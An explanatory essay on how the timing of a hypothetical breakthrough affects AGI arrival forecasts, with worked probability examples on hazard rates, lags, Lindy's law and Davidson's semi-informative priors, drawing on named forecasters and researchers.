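# How the timing of a breakthrough shapes forecasts of when AGI arrives

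## What a plateau-then-jump forecast assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The people who build AI disagree about how near it is. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs its rival Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

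Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with every cognitive capability humans have, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. This definition is stricter than the usual one, so it leads to a later forecast even when two people agree about the technology.

Many forecasters extrapolate a steadily rising measure of AI to estimate when it will reach human level. Others expect existing methods to keep improving without ever reaching that level, which would require a new discovery. On this view, AI plateaus and then jumps, and the date of AGI depends mostly on when the discovery comes.

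### A forecast is a spread over dates

Nobody can know what year AGI will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Most readers see only one number from that spread. It may be the most likely year (the mode), the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50% (the median), or the average of all dates weighted by their probabilities (the mean, or expected date).

These can lie far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI can arrive in only four years:

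| Arrival year | Probability | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2035 | 25% | 55% |
| 2041 | 25% | 80% |
| 2080 | 20% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2030. The median is 2035, because the cumulative probability passes 50% that year. The mean is 0.30 × 2030 + 0.25 × 2035 + 0.25 × 2041 + 0.20 × 2080 = 2044, a year in which this forecaster thinks AGI has no chance of arriving. If the last 20% moves from 2080 to 2130, the mean rises to 2054 and the other two figures don't change. If that 20% stands for "never", the mean is undefined, but the median is still 2035.

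Forecasts that depend on a discovery tend to have this lopsided shape because the discovery may come next year or take most of a century. So it matters which of the three numbers someone quotes.

Newspapers have confused the most likely year for AGI with other kinds of estimate. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human level in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, but the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland was 2031. When the group released a new forecasting model some months later, several newspapers reported that the predicted date had slipped. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new model's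 output when every input was fixed at its median value. That output can differ considerably from the median over many simulated runs. The newspapers also attributed the result to Kokotajlo, though the inputs were Lifland's. Both forecasters' medians had nevertheless moved later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035.

### The four premises

Most current AI systems belong to one paradigm, meaning a family of methods that share a basic design. The paradigm is that of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. A plateau-then-jump forecast combines four claims about this paradigm and whatever comes after it:

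1. Present methods keep improving.
2. They stop short of AGI.
3. A single discovery removes the obstacle.
4. AGI follows soon after.

A plateau here means a period in which AI keeps improving in useful ways but the methods in use cannot reach AGI. The word is misleading because it suggests no progress. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) expected none of the known ways of advancing AI to reach AGI, but he was reluctant to say "plateau" because he also expected progress to continue.

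The improvements can be spectacular. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He also said it did not mean AGI had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the work for months.

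That position is consistent, but almost any achievement short of AGI is compatible with a plateau, so the bare claim that AI is on one gives little idea of what AI will be able to do next year. The claim becomes testable only when a forecaster names the obstacle. Hassabis names several missing abilities: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, names AI's inability to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and points to the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars.

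A breakthrough, in a much narrower sense than the everyday one, is a discovery that removes the obstacle that kept earlier methods from reaching AGI. A technique that halves the cost of running an LLM may be worth billions of dollars, but it is a breakthrough in this sense only if cost was the obstacle. Nobody can therefore be sure that a discovery was the breakthrough until it has led to AGI.

A jump is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted, following a breakthrough.

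A forecaster can give up any one of the four premises and still have a forecast, though a different one.

If present methods might reach AGI without a breakthrough, AGI could arrive by two routes. On the incremental route, developers keep improving what they have. On the breakthrough route, a discovery comes first and AGI follows some time later. AGI arrives by whichever route finishes first, so allowing for the incremental route can only make the forecast earlier. A forecaster who is sure that present methods will be enough doesn't need to predict a breakthrough and can project the trend in current progress.

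AGI may instead need more than one discovery. Hassabis said at Davos that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". Marcus thinks LLMs must be combined with symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he also lists better construction of world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay *A Bear Case* wrote, "It's not clear that only one breakthrough is necessary." If several are missing, AGI has to wait for the last of them, so an early success with one is much weaker evidence that AGI is close than it seems.

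Someone can also accept that a new idea is necessary but deny that AGI will quickly follow it, as LeCun does. He regards LLMs as a dead end and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that model the world from video and other sensory data. But according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that the best case within five years is a well-founded belief that the field is on a good path. Human-level intelligence would take longer. On his view, the date of AGI depends on both when the discovery is made and how long the work after it takes, and the second may matter more.

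The remaining possibility is that present methods stop improving altogether. The date of AGI would still depend on when the discovery is made, but the field would by then have less money and fewer machines than it has now.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, comes closest to accepting all four premises as stated. He expects a different paradigm to replace LLMs, and he thinks it will take very little further work to get from that paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in essentially every field.

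### The breakthrough rate and the lag

A plateau-then-jump forecast depends mainly on the breakthrough rate and the lag. The breakthrough rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the chance per year that the breakthrough comes, given that it has not come yet. The lag is the time from the breakthrough to AGI.

House-hunting illustrates the rate and the lag. Suppose a family wants to live on one short street. Each year they are still waiting, there is a 10% chance that a house there comes up for sale, and that 10% is the rate. Once a house is on the market, the survey, the mortgage and the move take another six months, which is the lag.

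The 10% chance for each year applies only if no sale has happened yet. Seen from today, the chance that the first sale happens in exactly the fifth year is about 6.6%, because four years must first pass without one. If the family reaches the fifth year still waiting, the chance for that year is 10% again. With a constant rate, having waited longer does not make a sale more likely in the coming year. But the rate need not be constant. It would rise if the owners on the street were all nearing retirement, just as the breakthrough rate might rise if more people were looking. The formulas that turn a rate and a lag into an arrival date build on this idea of a chance for each year, given that the event has not happened yet.

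Separating the date of the discovery from the lag between discovery and AGI is useful even when only the final date seems to matter, because forecasts with the same final date can imply very different things about the years before it. A forecaster who expects the discovery around 2030 and a ten-year lag will name 2040, as will one who expects the discovery around 2040 and a lag of a few months. The first forecast implies a decade of visible work on the new method, while under the second there could be no sign in 2039 that AGI is a year away.

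### Reading a date off a trend

Trend forecasters instead choose something measurable, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level would amount to AGI, and extend the trend to find the date it reaches that level.

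In an invented example, AI can complete tasks that would take a person 8 hours, this length doubles every six months, and AGI corresponds to tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Going from 8 to 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings, so AGI is about four years away. Doubling the threshold adds only six months. If each doubling takes nine months instead of six, the wait becomes six years. All the uncertainty in this forecast is about the growth rate and the threshold, and more data can reduce at least the uncertainty about growth. By contrast, the date of a discovery with a constant 10% chance per year stays widely uncertain even to someone who knows the 10% exactly.

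The two kinds of forecaster should also react differently to news. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months of new evidence. Someone who believes that LLMs lack an essential ingredient has much less reason to change their forecast. They already expected present methods to produce better coding, and they learn little from it about when anyone will find the ingredient.

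So people can agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil is how far each trusts benchmarks as a proxy for progress towards human-level AI. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades off. But Epoch AI also found that, among forecasters in general, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected it later.

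In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the plateau-then-jump picture as a way to forecast when AGI will arrive. He recommends extrapolating from the current growth of LLMs, and thinks this may work even if AGI needs a new paradigm. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland also reject the picture in practice, since they derive their dates from trends without making them depend on a breakthrough.

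### When, how large and how fast

People who argue about plateaus and jumps often conflate three questions: when the breakthrough comes, how large a jump it causes, and how fast AI improves once AGI exists. Answering one does very little to answer the others.

A breakthrough could come soon and cause no jump. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would most likely start from wherever LLMs had stopped and improve at the same rate, so the change of method would hardly show on a graph of capability. Byrnes expects a very large jump, but that does not imply an early date. The size of the jump does not determine the length of the lag either. A large jump could follow a long lag if a new method spent ten years as a curiosity in academic papers and then overtook everything else within months.

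What happens after AGI is called takeoff. The AI Futures Project considers it at least as important to forecast as the arrival date, and notes that it gets far less attention. The term is also used loosely. The group starts the clock at "something like AGI or full coding automation", and full coding automation may come before AGI. Lifland's own figures from January 2026 show that the arrival date and the speed of takeoff are separate questions. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the group's model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model made progress between the two too slow. The model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

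## How the breakthrough's date moves the arrival date

On the breakthrough route, AGI's arrival date is the breakthrough's date plus the lag. A worked example shows how much each matters. Its rates, lags and percentages are illustrative, and time is measured from the start of 2027.

### A constant rate

Suppose the breakthrough rate is 5% a year and the lag is three years. A discovery can come on any day, so statisticians usually apply such a rate continuously rather than once a year. With a constant rate r, the chance that no breakthrough has come after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At 5%, that chance is 95% after one year, 61% after ten and 37% after twenty.

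The median wait is the time at which this chance has dropped to one half. Solving exp(−rt) = 0.5 gives t = ln 2 / r, which is 13.9 years. The mean wait is 1 / r, or 20 years. It is longer than the median because some possible waits are very long, with a 5% chance that the breakthrough takes more than 60 years. Adding the lag puts the median arrival of AGI 16.9 years away, in late 2043, and the mean 23 years away, at the start of 2050.

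If the rate is 10%, the median arrival is 9.9 years away and the mean is 13. Doubling the rate halves the wait for the breakthrough but doesn't change the lag, so the lag makes up a larger share of the total as the rate rises.

Small differences in the rate also matter much more when the rate is low. Going from 5% to 6% brings the median forward by 2.3 years, while going from 20% to 21% brings it forward by two months.

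### Adding the incremental route

Now suppose present methods have a 40% chance of reaching AGI without a breakthrough, spread evenly over the next ten years. This incremental route then has a 4% chance of producing AGI in each year until the start of 2037, and no chance after that. The chance that it has not produced AGI after t years is 1 − 0.04t for the first ten years and 60% from then on.

If the two routes to AGI are independent, the chance that AGI has not arrived by a given date is the product of the chances that each route has failed to produce it. Suppose the breakthrough rate is 5% a year. After 8.5 years, the chance that the incremental route has not produced AGI is 66%. The breakthrough route has a three-year lag, so it has produced AGI by then only if the breakthrough came in the first 5.5 years. The chance that it didn't is exp(−0.05 × 5.5), or 76%. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.76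 gives 0.50, so the median arrival time is 8.5 years from now.

| Years from the start of 2027 | Median arrival | Mean arrival | 90% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough route only, 5% | 16.9 | 23.0 | 49.1 |
| Breakthrough route only, 10% | 9.9 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Both routes, 5% | 8.5 | 15.7 | 38.8 |
| Both routes, 10% | 6.8 | 9.6 | 20.9 |

Doubling the breakthrough's rate brings the median forward by less than two years when both routes are open, compared with seven years when the breakthrough was the only way to AGI. The effect is smaller because the incremental route now supplies much of the 50% that defines the median. When the breakthrough's rate is 5%, the incremental route contributes a 34% chance of arrival by the median date, so the breakthrough route needs to contribute only 24%. The lag also matters more than before, because the breakthrough route can't lead to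 AGI in the first three years, however high its rate.

The breakthrough rate affects the late dates more than the median. After 2037 the incremental route can no longer produce AGI, so arrival depends entirely on the breakthrough. Doubling the breakthrough rate brings the date of 90% confidence forward by 18 years. Looking only at medians can therefore hide how much the rate affects the chance of a very long wait.

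The ten-year window is a simplification, and the incremental route may weaken with time. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, points out that by 2030 the AI industry will be using a huge share of the chips and memory that factories make. It will no longer be able to grow by taking chips from phones and games consoles, so he expects progress to slow if AGI has not arrived by then. A slowdown would put more of the 40% into the early years. If all of it fell in the first five years, the median at a 5% rate would be 6.6 years instead of 8.5.

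### When nobody knows the rate

So far the forecaster has known the breakthrough rate exactly, which no real forecaster does. In the next example, the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. For simplicity, the example covers only the wait for the breakthrough, without the lag or the incremental route.

If the yearly rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the median wait is 9 years. The mean wait is 27.5 years, halfway between the mean of 5 years at 20% and 50 years at 2%. Averaging the rates first is a mistake. It gives a rate of 11%, which implies a median wait of 6.3 years and a mean of 9.1 years, about a third of the correct mean.

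The gap between the median and mean wait can grow without limit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, considers a constant but unknown rate, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 20% a year, the median wait is about 8 years but the mean is infinite, because rates very close to zero imply enormous waits. A forecaster with these beliefs would bet at even odds on a breakthrough before 2035 but have no finite expected date to report. In such cases, the median and a late date, such as the one by which a breakthrough is 90% likely, are far more informative than the mean.

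### What a year without a breakthrough should do

If the rate of breakthroughs is known and constant, a forecaster learns nothing from a year without one, as in the house-hunting example. If the mean wait was 20 years in 2027 and no breakthrough comes, it is still 20 years in 2028. Each year without a breakthrough therefore makes the expected date exactly one year later.

If the forecaster is unsure of the breakthrough rate, each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low. The chance of going ten years without one is 82% if the rate is 2% a year, but only 14% if it is 20%. The forecaster began with equal odds on the two rates, so after those ten years the probability of the higher rate is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.819), or about 14%. The expected rate falls from 11% to about 4.6%.

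| No breakthrough by the start of | Probability that the rate is 20% | Expected rate | Median further wait | Mean further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 11.0% | 9.0 years | 27.5 years |
| 2028 | 46% | 10.2% | 10.4 years | 29.5 years |
| 2032 | 29% | 7.2% | 18.3 years | 37.0 years |
| 2037 | 14% | 4.6% | 27.1 years | 43.6 years |
| 2047 | 3% | 2.5% | 33.3 years | 48.8 years |

The first year of waiting pushes the expected date back by three years, one because a year has passed and two because the high rate has become less likely. Ten years of waiting push it back by 26 years. The forecaster's estimate of the rate changes over this time, even though the true rate is constant.

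By 2047 the forecaster has almost ruled out the 20% rate, and each further year moves the expected date by only about 1.2 years. Ord shows that the effect always fades if the rate has a minimum, here 2%. The effect never fades if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. In his example with a range of rates starting at zero, the median further wait eventually equals the time already spent waiting. This is a version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord finds that it can appear even when the underlying rate is rising, as long as the rise is slower than exponential and the starting rate is unknown.

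How far a forecaster should move also depends on how firm the original estimate was. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. He models the arrival of AGI itself, without a separate breakthrough, but the arithmetic of updating is the same. If the initial estimate for one year is 1/N, then after n failed years it becomes

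1 / (N + n/v),

where v measures how firmly the forecaster held the initial estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from 1/100. After 100 failed years, a forecaster with v = 1 should have dropped to 1/200, but one with v = 10 only to 1/110.

The formula also implies that failure should lower a pessimist's estimate proportionally less. With v = 1, it takes 100 failed years to halve an estimate of 1/100 and 1,000 to halve an estimate of 1/1,000. Davidson therefore argues that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely soon. Someone who gives it a very low chance must be relying mostly on an initial belief that AGI is very hard to build. He admits that assuming a constant chance of success each year is unrealistic.

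Waiting affects the incremental route differently, because that route can succeed only within ten years. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, study the same structure in a search for a lost letter that may or may not be in a desk. In a version that uses their device of locked drawers, the letter is equally likely to be in any of 25 drawers, 15 of which are locked. The ten unlocked drawers stand for the ten years of the incremental route, and the chance that the letter is in one of them is 40%. After five unlocked drawers turn out to be empty, 20 drawers remain, five of them unlocked. The chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer has fallen to 25%, but the chance that it is in the next one opened has risen from 1 in 25 to 1 in 20.

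So the forecaster should become less confident that present methods will ever be enough, but think it slightly more likely that they will succeed next year. People find this hard. In a group of 61 students, nobody who was asked for numerical answers to the original desk problem got them right, and many answered as if the empty drawers made no difference. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers are empty and may open them again. In that case, each failure lowers both the chance of ever succeeding and the chance of succeeding on the next try. The search for a breakthrough at an unknown rate is more like this, because there is no list of places to look that gets shorter with each failure.

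Combining the two routes gives a median wait for AGI of 8.5 years in 2027, assuming a known breakthrough rate of 5% and a three-year lag. If neither AGI nor the breakthrough has come by 2032, the median wait is 11.1 years, and if neither has come by 2037, it is 16.9 years. The median arrival date therefore moves from mid-2035 to late 2053, even though the breakthrough rate is known throughout.

Progress with present methods can bring the forecast date closer even in a year without a breakthrough. Wiblin shortened his forecast by about a year in the first half of 2026, largely because useful AI agents had arrived earlier than he expected and AI companies' revenue had grown so fast. He knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning, that had made those agents possible. In the worked example, one uneventful year moves the median date from mid-2035 to spring 2036. But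 if progress during that year persuades the forecaster that present methods have a 50% chance of being enough over the remaining nine years, the median moves to the start of 2035 instead.

### "AGI is always N years away"

If the breakthrough has a known, constant chance of arriving each year, a consistent forecaster will keep putting AGI the same number of years away until the breakthrough comes. Critics often point out that AGI has long been forecast to be a couple of decades away, but this pattern is consistent with a constant rate. At 5% a year, with a three-year lag and no incremental route, the median is 17 years away in 2027, and it will still be 17 years away in 2047 if the breakthrough has not come. Under the original forecast, there was a 37% chance of waiting at least that long for the breakthrough, so such a wait would not show that the forecast was wrong.

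Repeating the same number still counts against a forecaster when the event keeps not happening. Each time the median wait passes without the event, the forecaster has seen an outcome they gave a 50% chance. If someone says for ten years that the breakthrough is two years away, five such waits have passed in a row, which had a 1 in 32 chance by their own forecasts. Elon Musk predicted in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. He generally sounded much surer than 50%, but even at 50%, ten misses in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

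A fixed N is also suspicious because a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should predict a longer wait after each year without a breakthrough, as in the table above. Someone who says "17 years" decade after decade is implicitly claiming either to know the rate so well that no amount of waiting could change their estimate, or to have evidence that the rate has risen, perhaps because more people are looking. If they can't say which, and never said how long a wait without success would make them lower the rate, the fixed number has become an excuse. A forecaster whose predicted date moves back by more than a year each year can be more honest, even though the forecast looks worse.

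The forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't fit the pattern of a fixed N. From its record of past statements, the AI Futures Project estimates that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By December 2022 it was 2027, and it stayed there until January 2025, so the wait got shorter throughout. His median then moved later over the following year. Eli Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and it also moved earlier for several years before moving later. Both men changed their forecasts mostly in response to particular evidence and arguments, such as benchmark results and corrections to their model, not simply because another year had passed.

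### Are the two routes independent?

Multiplying the chances for the two routes is correct only if knowing how one will turn out wouldn't change the chances for the other. There are good reasons to think it would, but some imply a positive correlation between the routes and others a negative one.

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the leading AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still get better with scale. If scaling stopped improving LLMs, he expects there would be a few months of confusion before the companies tried the proposals they already have. On this view, breakthroughs come faster if present methods fall short, which is the only case where AGI needs one.

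But AGI might be harder than people think, which would make present methods more likely to fail and the missing idea harder to find. The two routes would therefore tend to be slow together.

We can test the size of the effect by keeping the average breakthrough rate at 5% but letting the rate depend on whether present methods suffice. The lag stays at three years and the incremental route's chance at 40%.

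| Assumption | Rate if present methods suffice | Rate if they fall short | Median arrival | Mean arrival | 90% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies search only if LLMs fall short | 0% | 8.3% | 7.7 years | 11.0 years | 24.5 years |
| Independent routes | 5% | 5% | 8.5 years | 15.7 years | 38.8 years |
| AGI is easy or hard by both routes | 8% | 3% | 9.6 years | 23.6 years | 62.7 years |

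The independence assumption has little effect on the median, which changes by only about two years from the top row to the bottom. It affects the late dates much more, with the date of 90% confidence falling 38 years later in the bottom row than in the top one.

The top row is also generous to Alexander's argument, because it assumes companies search from 2027 in every world where LLMs fall short, even though they can't know in advance that LLMs will. If they don't start until 2032, and the rate is 8.3% from then on, the median is 10.2 years, which is later than with independent routes. His argument therefore depends on companies noticing quickly that scaling has stopped working, and on one of their existing ideas being the right one.

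Noticing that a breakthrough is needed may be the harder part. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents would need a major new ingredient before they could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to a new model that, as far as he could tell, had come from more data and computing power. After several false alarms like that, companies might reasonably wait a year or two before believing that they really did need a breakthrough.

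The kind of dependence also determines how a real stall in LLM progress should change the forecast. The forecaster should raise the estimated breakthrough rate if companies would respond to the stall by looking harder for a new method, and lower it if the stall is a sign that AGI is hard by any route.

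## Estimating the chance of a breakthrough in a given year

The worked examples so far assumed a breakthrough rate of 5% or 10% a year. Nobody can measure the real rate by counting past cases, because no discovery has yet led to AGI, so some forecasters infer a rate from how long people have already waited. Scott Alexander and Tom Davidson both do this with almost identical arithmetic, but they start from different waiting periods. Alexander uses the time since the last big advance in AI and gets a 53% chance of another within ten years. Davidson counts the years in which researchers have failed to build AGI, and a typical version of his method gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years.

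### Waiting times between past advances

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander estimated the wait for another advance as large as the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years earlier, and he put the median wait at nine more years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), which he dates to 2010, he put the median at sixteen years. He gave a 25% chance that the wait would be less than about three years for an advance the size of the transformer, and less than about five for one the size of deep learning.

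These figures come from the Lindy effect, which he calls Lindy's law. He explains the intuition in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a geyser. If a passer-by reads on a sign that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the passer-by would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous gap between eruptions.

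To turn this into a formula, suppose the last advance is a years old and we are at a random moment in the gap before the next one. The next advance will come within t years if the a years already gone make up at least a/(a + t) of the whole gap. Since we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap, the chance of that is

t / (a + t).

With a = 9, this reaches 25% at 3 years and 50% at 9 years. With a = 16, it reaches 25% at 5.3 years and 50% at 16 years.

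The chance that the advance has not come after t years is a/(a + t), and the implied yearly rate at that point is 1/(a + t). For an advance like the transformer, the rate starts at 11% a year and falls to 5.6% after nine more years without one and to 2.8% after 27.

Because the rate keeps falling, very long waits remain quite likely. There is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, compared with 30 years if the rate were constant and the median were still nine. The mean wait is infinite, and capping the longest waits gives a mean that depends on the cap. If we count every wait of over 100 years as exactly 100, the mean is 22 years. It rises to 42 years with a cap of 1,000 years and 63 with a cap of 10,000.

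Alexander argued that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm can't assume it is far away, since they should give the discovery a 25% chance of coming within three to five years. That figure follows from the formula, but so does a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for another like deep learning. The formula is therefore a reason to be less confident that the discovery is decades away, but it doesn't show that the discovery is near.

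"Lindy's law" can refer to the mean instead of the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law as expected remaining life being proportional to current age. If the mean remaining wait equals the age, the median is 41% of the age, or 3.7 years for the transformer. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but his numbers are medians.

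The geyser argument assumes that the passer-by arrives at a random moment, but people may be especially likely to ask about AGI soon after a big advance has made AI impressive. In that case, more of the gap lies ahead than the formula implies. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) reaches the same formula without random arrival. It assumes that events come at a constant but unknown rate, and it uses starting beliefs about the rate that don't depend on whether time is in months or years. On this reading, the forecaster's estimate of the rate falls while the true rate stays constant, as in the earlier example with two possible rates.

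Sevilla and Erdil's derivation also shows how little one date can tell us. If T is the time since the earliest event on a list and k is the number of later events, the chance of no further event in t years is (T/(T + t))^k. With only one event, k is zero and the formula gives the absurd result that another event is impossible. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary event, a "virtual success", which gives Alexander's formula. His estimate therefore depends on one real advance and one imaginary one. They warn that the virtual success makes the rule too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the wait so far has been short.

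Adding real dates can change the estimate noticeably. Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more happened about seven years before they wrote. From that date alone, they calculated a 52% chance of another before 2030. Using the last three earthquakes gave 62%, and using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, gave 56%.

### Counting the years without AGI

In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. His definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one because it also requires AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

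The simplest approach is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Before any failures, that is 1/2. The founders of the field would therefore have had to expect AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Davidson replaced the rule with a more flexible one that has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance of success on the first attempt, before any evidence from failure. He uses 1/300 for one year of research.
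- **Virtual successes:** a number that is higher the more firmly the forecaster holds that initial estimate. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1.
- **Start date:** the time from which failures count as evidence, usually 1956.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a given increase in computing power.

Take a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 70 failed years since 1956. With one virtual success, each failed year adds 1 to the 300, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/371, and so on. The chance that ten years in a row all fail is

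369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

because every other number cancels. That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years.

The first-trial probability affects the estimate most. As of the end of 2020, Davidson calculated a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, 4.2% with 1/300 and 12% with 1/50. Halving the virtual successes lowered the 4.2% only to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 raised it only to 4.8%. How one counts failures matters little because they barely lower an estimate that starts so low.

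The choice of trial has a larger effect. A trial can be a calendar year, but it can also be a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, or in the largest amount of compute used to train a model. The number of trials per year then depends on how fast the field is growing. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, AI gets about ten trials a year and a typical field about four.

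| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each of these definitions a 30% weight and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

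These inputs are now old. The largest training run as of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, and AI companies have since spent far more. Some years have also passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left.

### Why the answers are so far apart

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failed years, the chance of AGI within t years is t/(N + n − 1 + t). This is Alexander's formula with N + n − 1 in place of the age of the last advance. In the worked case N + n − 1 is 369, compared with his 9, so the median further wait is 369 years. Seventy of those years are the actual wait since 1956, and the other 299 come from the initial belief that AGI would be hard.

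In Alexander's method, the invention of the transformer in 2017 resets the clock to zero and makes another large advance more likely than it seemed the year before. Davidson's calendar-year version counts 2017 as one more year without AGI, no different from 1974.

They also predict different events. An advance as large as the transformer need not remove the obstacle that keeps AI from reaching AGI, so Alexander's figures are not yet a breakthrough rate. Suppose each such advance has some fixed chance q of being the breakthrough. If the advances come at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is qt/(a + qt). With a = 9, this gives:

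| Chance that an advance as large as the transformer is the breakthrough | Median wait for the breakthrough | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 years | 53% |
| 50% | 18 years | 36% |
| 25% | 36 years | 22% |
| 10% | 90 years | 10% |
| 1 in 41 | 369 years | 2.6% |

The bottom row matches the worked example from Davidson's method, if we ignore the lag between a breakthrough and AGI. His calendar-year version is therefore about as pessimistic as believing that it will take, on average, 41 breakthroughs as important as the transformer to find the right one for AGI. Anyone who thinks that present methods lack a single ingredient, and that many people are looking for it, will find that hard to accept. The top row is equally hard to defend, because it assumes that the next big idea in AI must be the missing one.

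Anything from 10% to 50% seems reasonable, which puts the ten-year chance between 10% and 36%. Waiting times can't narrow this range further, so a forecaster has to judge what LLMs lack and whether the next large advance is likely to supply it.

### Which advances count

Alexander's list of landmarks starts with neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, in 1967. Deep learning and the transformer come later, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers and made chatbots practical. The list then adds chain of thought (2024), in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

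He treats the list as a family tree and asks how far back AGI and LLMs would share an ancestor. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. On his reading, LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so the field needs to replace only the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may take a larger change. The further back the wrong turn lies, the longer the predicted wait:

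| Last advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
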